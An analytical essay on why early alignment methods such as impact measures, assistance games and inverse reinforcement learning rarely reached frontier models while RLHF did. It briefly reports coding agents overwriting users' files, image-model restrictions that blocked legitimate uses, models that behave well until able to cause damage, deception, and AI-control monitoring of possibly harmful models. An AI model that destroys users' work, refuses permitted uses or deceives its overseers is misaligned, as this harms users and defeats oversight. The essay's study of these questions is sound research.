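Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Researchers took decades to widely accept deep neural networks after most of the components existed, because ordinary processors were badly suited to the calculations. Graphics chips, designed for video games, suited them well. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Hooker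 argues that hardware can also hold back new ideas, such as capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised chips could lock in today's language models in the same way.

This account fits the success of comparisons better. A reward model is a language model that outputs a number, so it runs on the same chips and much of the same code as the model it trains. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is even more convenient because it works much like ordinary fine-tuning, and it spread quickly through published recipes. Methods that search through possible futures, or simulate two futures for every action, fit this hardware and code much less well.

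But suitable hardware wasn't enough for every method. Google DeepMind's version of IRL adds one term to the usual loss for next-token prediction, and norm classifiers are ordinary language models. Neither is known to have become part of frontier training. Hooker claims that an idea can fail for lack of a single condition, which is close to the third premise, but she doesn't claim that good hardware guarantees success. She also admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so her account is easier to apply to past successes than to test.

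### Which years the technical explanation covers

Technical obstacles are a good explanation for why assistance games, impact measures, and norms that depended on a fixed list of states did not reach large-scale systems from 2016 to about 2022. Nobody could have trained GPT-3 with any of these methods as published. Technical obstacles also explain the absence of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) until about 2024, when its need for repeated planning stopped being a barrier. They do not explain the absence of norm classifiers at any point.

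The technical explanation became weaker for impact measures once companies began to sell coding agents in 2025. Unlike a chatbot, a coding agent works in a file system that it can damage. Its developer can compare the files with an untouched copy after each task. The files serve as the description of the world that an impact measure needs, and the copy serves as the do-nothing baseline. The developer would still have to choose how heavily to penalize changes and decide which changes the task required. Both are hard, but a company could start experimenting with its existing tools. The explanation has weakened more recently for assistance games, and to a lesser extent, because simulated users are still a poor guide to what people want.

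## Whether the reasons were economic

Technical obstacles don't fully explain why developers passed over most of the early methods. Perhaps these methods would simply have cost companies more than they were worth. That argument has three premises:

1. Companies adopt a training method when it adds more to a product's value than it costs.
2. Learning from comparisons did this as soon as OpenAI applied it to a product.
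3. Penalties for side effects and deference to the user make a model worse at its tasks, and buyers didn't pay for the harm that these methods prevent.

### What InstructGPT cost

Ouyang and colleagues give the compute for their largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
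|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning, with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to preserving abilities the model already had. For each of the 256,000 answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained it on eight passages of pretraining text. If every passage filled the limit of about 2,000 tokens, the passages would have taken about 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that learning from comparisons takes about 0.2% of pretraining compute, which is close to the remaining 10 or so petaflop/s-days.

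The labelling was a small operation too. The 40 or so contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference at from $1 to over $10. At $10 per prompt, the rankings would have cost $330,000.

Salaries, software and failed experiments add a good deal to this cost. Jan Leike, a leader of the InstructGPT team, roughly guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Lambert reports that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs. Ten times 1.6% is 16%, which is within Leike's range. Much of this is a one-off cost. The whole process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse its data and code. A company that wanted to add an impact measure would have to pay for its development from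 scratch, which favours the method already in use even if both cost the same to run.

People preferred the answers of OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. These findings strongly support the premise that learning from comparisons brought an immediate economic return.

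### Cheaper feedback since 2022

Developers kept paying human judges after AI judges became good enough, so cost was not all that mattered. Lambert estimates that a preference from a frontier model costs less than one cent. A budget of $500,000, which he describes as a fairly small contract for human data, would buy 50,000 human preferences at $10 each or more than 50 million from a model.

Developers have only partly replaced human data with AI-generated data. According to Lambert, model-written answers have largely replaced human-written demonstrations, but frontier laboratories still regard human preferences as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find that AI preferences work about as well. He describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased, and AI preferences as consistent but more biased. He also thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference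 data that never contributed to a final model. Companies evidently expect human preferences to add enough to justify paying over 100 times as much for them as for AI preferences.

Training with automatic checks requires no judge, but it still takes a lot of computing. After the research institute Ai2 released its Olmo 3 reasoning model, it continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $226,000, roughly half as much as the small data contract. Someone also has to supply problems with checkable answers. In return, the company gets a model that is better at mathematics and programming, an improvement customers can notice.

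### The alignment tax

A method can be cheap to run and still make the product worse. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the name for this loss to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two scores on tests of general ability:

alignment tax = score before alignment training − score after alignment training

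Ouyang and colleagues measured the tax on standard language tests. The table shows their results for the largest models when the prompt contained no worked examples. Scores are out of 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in | Remaining tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 4 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 12 |
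| Translation from French | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 5 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | −3 |

Mixing pretraining text into the training removed most of the loss on two of the tests and turned the loss on a third into a gain, but it hardly helped on DROP. When the prompt included worked examples, the loss on DROP shrank to about 2 points and the loss on SQuAD disappeared. Part of the loss may therefore have come from how the model phrased its answers, since both tests compare its wording with a short reference answer.

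Anthropic's researchers found that the alignment tax depended on a model's size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) reports that a prompt telling models to be helpful, honest and harmless made small models worse at programming but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports similar results for RLHF. Small models did much worse after the training, while the two larger ones improved on tests without worked examples and did as well as before on tests with them.

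*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that a model lost more of its pretrained abilities as RLHF raised its reward. Of the methods tested, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best compromise between reward and retained abilities.

The problem returned with reasoning models. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models trained first to reason and then to be safe. The safety training worked, but the models reasoned less well afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that, of the two safety datasets in that study, the one that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities. The survey concludes that remedies reduce the damage but leave a slight loss.

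Researchers have kept looking for better ways to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including using safety examples with shorter reasoning and freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) first teaches a model to reason about safety, then applies reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards to moderately difficult examples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that studies of the tax measure different things and together don't justify assuming that safety must make a model less useful.

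The baselines also differ. *SAVeR²* compares a model with the same reasoning model just before safety training, whereas Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a pretrained model that was awkward to use. A model can become slightly less useful in its last stage of training and still be far more valuable than the pretrained model.

### What buyers pay for

The studies of reasoning models mostly concern training to refuse harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about deference or side-effect penalties. No developer has published how much either would reduce a frontier model's performance. In small experiments such as SafeLife, side-effect penalties raised performance on some tasks and lowered it on others. Deference has a more obvious drawback, because every question takes up the user's time.

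A buyer should accept such a cost if it is less than the average loss it prevents. Suppose a coding agent destroys $5,000 worth of work once in every 10,000 tasks, an average loss of 50 cents per task. A penalty prevents this but makes the agent fail one more task in every 100. If each task is worth $20, the penalty costs 20 cents per task and is worth having. On a chatbot that can't delete anything, the same penalty would cost 20 cents per task without preventing any loss. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company could reasonably ignore side effects in 2022 and care about them in 2025. Buyers may also underestimate a rare loss they have never suffered, and sometimes the damage falls on somebody else.

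There is very little evidence about what buyers do. Leike suggests measuring the tax by how much extra computing a model needs in use to regain its old performance. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thought that even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. Leike calls this only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. The example is also a poor guide to side-effect penalties, because a penalty that saved a buyer's files would benefit her, unlike DALL·E 2's restrictions.

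### When companies adopted each method

Commercial value explains OpenAI's use of learning from comparisons only from 2022. It explains why the company kept the method, but not why the method was ready when the company needed it. Before 2022, OpenAI had supported the work for years as safety research. Its announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, states that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. OpenAI may have hoped for an eventual profit, but in 2017 it could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT.

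Ouyang and colleagues also had a safety reason for wanting a low alignment tax, since a high one would give people a reason to use more capable, unaligned models. They deliberately made their safety research easy for companies to adopt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly advises developers of safety techniques to keep capability loss and complexity low and to fit the technique into existing training. Its own method only adds synthetic text to the data a developer already uses.

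Work on side effects fits the economic explanation better. OpenAI began to train models not to overwrite users' edits once it was selling coding agents that overwrote them. But the same agents also made damage easier to measure, so the technical and economic explanations predict the same date. The choice of remedy is more informative than the timing, because OpenAI trained against a kind of damage it had seen its agents do, which is easier to justify to a business than a general penalty against damage that may never occur.

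Google Maps is stronger evidence that the reasons were partly economic. Google's researchers did a good deal of engineering to make inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fast enough for a worldwide road network, and the recommended routes improved. This suggests that companies will work to remove technical obstacles when doing so could improve a product, and that some of the obstacles to the other methods lasted because nobody had enough reason to remove them.

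Lambert and colleagues offer a different explanation for why research on RLHF for language models rarely mentions IRL. They attribute it mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. If so, developers may never have weighed the costs of IRL against its benefits. The reasons could still be economic, because small models trained with IRL did only as well as those trained with ordinary fine-tuning or slightly better, which is a weak reason to change a method that already works. Both explanations fit what is publicly known.

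It is harder to judge whether norm classifiers were left out for economic reasons. Ouyang and colleagues cite the work on the normative prior, so OpenAI knew about it when building InstructGPT. The company also had a commercial reason to prevent offensive answers. One economic explanation is that a reward model can learn to mark down offensive answers along with other bad ones, so a separate classifier would add work but little value. This is plausible, but confirming it would take a direct comparison of the two.

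### A prediction that could fail

The economic explanation can fit almost any outcome after the fact, because its defenders can infer whether a method was worth its cost from whether a company adopted it. OpenAI, for example, accepted restrictions that made DALL·E 2 less useful, which seems to contradict the premise that companies adopt what pays. But a defender can always preserve the premise by counting the value of avoiding a scandal. Testing the explanation requires estimating the costs and benefits before companies make their choice.

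Researchers could use OpenAI's overwriting tests to check the economic explanation. Suppose they showed that an impact measure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for not overwriting data from 0.83 to 0.95 without making it complete fewer tasks correctly, needed little extra computing, and also prevented kinds of damage nobody had trained against. Customers have already lost files and complained publicly, so if the economic explanation is right, at least one company selling coding agents should adopt the method within about two years. If the companies knew of the result and none of them did, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. It would also be strong evidence against it if companies, without pressure from customers, insurers, regulators or courts, adopted a penalty that made their agents clearly worse at their work.

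No published result for a frontier model meets these conditions. The closest is *RLVP*, which penalises agents for breaking rules, but the researchers had to write the rules themselves.

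## Whether the reasons were sociological

The sociological explanation is that language-model teams adopted the methods their colleagues were working on and hardly considered the rest. One premise is that engineers learn a training method mostly from shared code and from colleagues who have used it, because a paper leaves out much of what they need to know. The other premises concern where each technique was developed. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them close to the language-model teams, developed learning from human comparisons. OpenAI supported this research for five years before it applied the method to a product, so somebody at the company must have wanted the work for reasons other than a product. University researchers developed assistance games and norm learning, often presenting them at other conferences, and much of the discussion of impact measures took place on online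 forums.

This implies that a frontier laboratory should start using a neglected method after the method's inventor joins. Public evidence can test this prediction.

### Who worked where

| Researcher | Early method | Employer or university at the time | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Human comparisons | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center |
| Jan Leike | Human comparisons | DeepMind | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
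| Dario Amodei | Human comparisons | OpenAI | Anthropic, as chief executive |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistance games | Berkeley | MIT |
| Anca Dragan | Assistance games | Berkeley | Google DeepMind |
| Rohin Shah | Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) | Berkeley | Google DeepMind |
| Victoria Krakovna | Relative reachability | DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Alex Turner | Attainable utility preservation (AUP) | Oregon State | Google DeepMind |
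| Mark Riedl | Norms from stories | Georgia Tech | No move to a frontier laboratory known |
| Matthias Scheutz | Norms in temporal logic | Tufts | No move to a frontier laboratory known |

The division between companies and universities is real, but it has exceptions on both sides. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk about her move to industry, Dragan (2023) recalls that a colleague at Berkeley was already learning rewards from choices between two options in 2015 and 2016. So the university group best known for assistance games was also working on comparisons, but it worked mainly with robots, while OpenAI had a team training large language models.

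Krakovna, by contrast, developed relative reachability inside DeepMind. Two of her co-authors, Miljan Martic and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, had also worked on the 2017 paper on human preferences. A copy of her publication list on Longterm Wiki shows both men on her 2020 side-effects paper as well, with a link to public code. Only the human preferences method reached language models, so working at DeepMind with a very senior co-author was evidently not enough to get a method adopted.

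### Christiano's plan for RLHF

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human evaluations in 2015. He thought this was simpler than formally defining human values or low impact. He expected basic versions to run into trouble eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well until it was able to do serious damage. He mainly wanted to study remedies, such as having AI systems help people with the judging. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so the remedies didn't interest them. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

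When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using an algorithm in place of human judges. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real people would make a more convincing demonstration. The same year, Christiano built a prototype for language with Alec Radford, using an older type of neural network, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined in mid-2017, then started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure while colleagues were developing GPT-2. It finished its first project in 2019, though Christiano had hoped to be done by mid-2018.

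Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some team members began to apply it to OpenAI's products, an effort that Ryan Lowe eventually led. Christiano went back to theoretical work at the start of 2021, and Leike took his place. By the time of his AXRP interview that year, Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center.

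This history supports the sociological explanation better than any list of employers does. The work survived a failed prototype and a long delay because several people at one company wanted it to succeed, and because the company was building the language models they needed. No public account describes a comparable team for assistance games or impact measures.

But Christiano also had a technical reason for neglecting the alternatives. He thinks that much of the older alignment research dealt with parts of a problem that RLHF already solves, and that a lot of it was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of human feedback. Training a simulated robot in 2017 took only 700 human comparisons. Anyone who shared his view had little reason to build the alternatives.

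### Would somebody else have built it?

Who happened to work at OpenAI matters less to RLHF's adoption if another company would soon have developed the method anyway. Christiano argued in 2023 that others would have done so once it became commercially important. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed at length online. Both were mainly concerned with whether safety researchers had sped up AI development by making language models more useful.

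Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. If the method was that valuable and its development inevitable, other companies should already have been using it. But Anthropic was the only other laboratory he knew of with its own RLHF pipeline, and he discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

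Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could talk to it directly, and because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He believed a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. As evidence, he said he had seen only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models, one fine-tuned on demonstrations and the other trained with RLHF. He also believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without help from safety research. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 did so well.

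Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He asked for an example of a team at another organisation with no connection to Christiano. He later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies, as an example of what happens without RLHF. The evidence was weak because it rested on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. Another participant pointed out that the chatbot kept repeating itself, which older models trained without RLHF did not do, so Microsoft may have trained it badly.

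Natasha Jaques's research on human preferences in dialogue is at least a partial example of what Habryka asked for. She discussed it on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, and OpenAI cites it. Her work makes it likely that somebody would have applied the idea to language models without Christiano, though turning a research project into a product takes much more work.

The first large systems fit Habryka's account better. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had each used RLHF to train an assistant that followed instructions or held conversations. Each had employed people who worked on the 2017 paper or the 2019 one on GPT-2, including Amodei at Anthropic and Irving at DeepMind. Later companies, such as DeepSeek, could follow published recipes without hiring the inventors. The inventors seem to have mattered a great deal for the first few adoptions and very little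 after that. Without them, RLHF would probably have arrived later, and companies might have used imitation or some cruder method in the meantime. Nothing in the exchange suggests that they would have used an impact measure or an assistance game instead.

### Conferences, code and grants

Separate conferences explain little about why so few of these techniques reached large-scale systems. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 and the one on human preferences in 2017. In 2020 it accepted Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, Krakovna and colleagues' second paper on side effects, and Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments. Anyone who followed the conference could have come across all of them.

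The premise fits norm learning better. Frazier and colleagues, for example, presented their comic-strip classifier at a much smaller conference on AI, ethics and society. Even so, OpenAI's researchers knew of the work that followed from the classifier.

Forums mattered most for impact measures. Turner introduced AUP in a forum post, and he said on AXRP that the 2019 paper was originally meant to demonstrate and explain the approach. DeepMind's researchers also shared *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post from their safety blog, with the same community. These readers were knowledgeable, but they were more interested in long-term risk than in near-term products.

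DeepMind's public code for side-effect penalties ran in small simulated worlds, so a language-model team would have had to start again. The benchmarks had the same limitation. As late as 2021, BASALT, a competition on learning from human feedback (listed in the notes to Shah's interview on TalkRL), was set in Minecraft. Its organisers included Shah, Dragan, Russell and Abbeel. A developer couldn't have used BASALT, SafeLife or the gridworlds to find out whether a method would improve a chatbot.

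The clearest evidence on funding concerns a grant that Turner received. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes a statement by Habryka, a funder who supported the grant but thought the research very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the central problems of alignment. Several researchers he had consulted agreed. He wanted to support the way Turner worked rather than the direction he had chosen, and he considered it necessary that some people whose judgement he trusted were excited about impact measures. RLHF, by contrast, had a salaried team at a company with its own language models.

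### The inventors at Google DeepMind

Of the seven people in the table who worked on methods other than human comparisons, four have worked at Google DeepMind. Krakovna was there from the start, and Dragan, Shah and Turner joined later. If methods spread mainly through people, the neglected methods should have appeared in Gemini.

Dragan had the most authority to bring in such a method. She joined in 2023 as director for AI safety and alignment, on leave from Berkeley, where the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page still lists her among its faculty. Two years later, the abstract of her conference talk *What to optimize for* described her laboratory's research on how agents can do what people want without unintended side effects. She wrote that this experience was "coming in handy" in the work on Gemini, but she did not name a method.

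Dragan's group at Berkeley has continued to research assistance, though her team at Google DeepMind is not known to train models with it. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, a summary of current work, lists her and Russell among the researchers in the area. She is an author of two of the results it includes, AssistanceZero and the coding assistant that leaves real choices to the user.

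The others have moved on to different problems. Krakovna says in *Victoria Krakovna*, a short professional profile, that she now studies whether models deceive their developers and how to contain them if they do. She lists side effects under past research. Turner still described himself in 2026 as a research scientist at the company, but he had stopped working on impact measures in June 2022, before he joined. In one of his later projects there, he and his colleagues trained a model to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as a hint of what the user believes or wording meant to trick it into answering a harmful request. They tested the method on a version of Gemini.

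When Turner began working on AUP, he expected advanced AI to come from robots and game-playing agents that learned by reinforcement. He has said he lost interest because language models instead learned a great deal about what people mean. In 2024 he wrote that a robot built on a language model might break a vase by accident, but would be unlikely to smash things to finish sooner if it understood that its owner wanted a clean room. He still thought AUP might one day help such agents check with their users before doing anything drastic, though he added that simply telling them to check might work just as well.

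Shah has thought about assistance games in a similar way. He finds them useful for working out how a system should behave once people are using it, but he is less sure what they imply for training, because most of it usually happens without a person involved.

### One model and a hundred requirements

Shah now leads the team responsible for the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he explained in detail to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, why safety research is hard to put into practice there. A single set of model weights has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, including following instructions, running fast and handling many languages. A change that makes the model safer can harm something seemingly unrelated, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time, although Shah says it does care about safety.

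He says his team has plenty of ideas and increasingly needs people who will do the obvious thing and get it into the product. He advises outside researchers to treat companies as apathetic rather than hostile, to specify what a company should do, and to show that it won't harm anything else. An impact measure would struggle to meet that standard. Its advocates would have to find a penalty weight that protects users' files without making the model overly cautious, then show that the same weight doesn't worsen its mathematics or translation.

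Shah named work on AI control by Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, as the outside research that had helped most. AI control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm, for instance by having a weaker but more trusted model monitor it. Shah's colleagues had always planned to monitor their systems, and Redwood gave them a way to compare how safe and useful different arrangements would be.

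Other companies have taken up control. Irving, who left DeepMind for what is now the UK AI Security Institute, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had control safeguards when the institute began studying them. He writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors.

These cases count against the first premise of the sociological explanation. An outside group's published research influenced Google DeepMind, while methods invented by the company's own researchers stayed out of its models, as far as anyone knows. The difference may be that a monitor can run alongside a model without altering its weights. Shah says the filters around Gemini are much easier to change than Gemini itself. The techniques from the gridworld years were all ways of training an agent, so a company would have to build them into the model, the part of the system that is hardest to change.

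Google discloses so little about Gemini's training that it could be using one of these methods without outsiders knowing. Still, Dragan, Shah and Turner have all talked publicly about how their earlier research relates to their current work, and none of them has mentioned Google doing so.

### Had the methods already stalled?

Perhaps the sociological explanation reverses cause and effect, and researchers left because their methods had stopped making progress. The timing of doubts about the methods helps to distinguish the two explanations. If language models drew people away from promising research, serious doubts should mostly date from after GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, whereas they should be older if the research had already stalled.

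The reasons inverse reinforcement learning did not reach large-scale systems were under discussion by 2018, when Perry asked in a podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, what complicated the method and what approach researchers should take instead. Shah was then trying to infer people's biases along with their goals. He and his colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans in a gridworld, while also fitting a reward. With no further assumptions, an agent that pursued the inferred reward earned about zero on average. To do better, the researchers had to reveal the true reward for some tasks or start by assuming that the person planned almost perfectly.

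By December 2020, when he discussed this work on AXRP, Shah no longer accepted the reasoning behind it, which was that a superintelligent machine would maximise some fixed measure of value and so had to be given the right one. He had also come to think that the simple model his project had tried to improve on, which treats people as noisy but roughly sensible, was a reasonable choice. Dragan said in 2023 that she had worked on modelling people for a long time and made "very little progress", and that she now hoped large models could help because they understand human behaviour better.

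Impact measures also had critics before GPT-3, as Habryka's statement shows, but their results were still improving. Turner and colleagues published the SafeLife experiments in 2020, and scaling up had been easier than Turner expected. He stopped two years later, and by then the field had changed. In Perry's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, the topics after a question about how the field had changed in the past year are large language models and foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Both readings are partly true here, since researchers had good reasons for doubt and also had more exciting work to move to.

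Assistance games are the best evidence that researchers neglected a workable method. AssistanceZero extended AlphaZero, which dates from 2017, and needed very little human data, yet nobody built it until 2025. The group that did included two of the inventors of assistance games, who could hardly have scaled the method up so far if it had reached a dead end in 2018. A larger team might have built it years earlier, though it would have paid more for computing.

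The most useful evidence would be a record of what happened inside the laboratories, but no such record is public. If Google DeepMind had tried to train a version of Gemini on an assistance game and dropped it because the results were poor, that would favour the view that the methods failed on their merits. If nobody there tried, even with Dragan and Shah in charge of safety, competing priorities would be the more likely cause.
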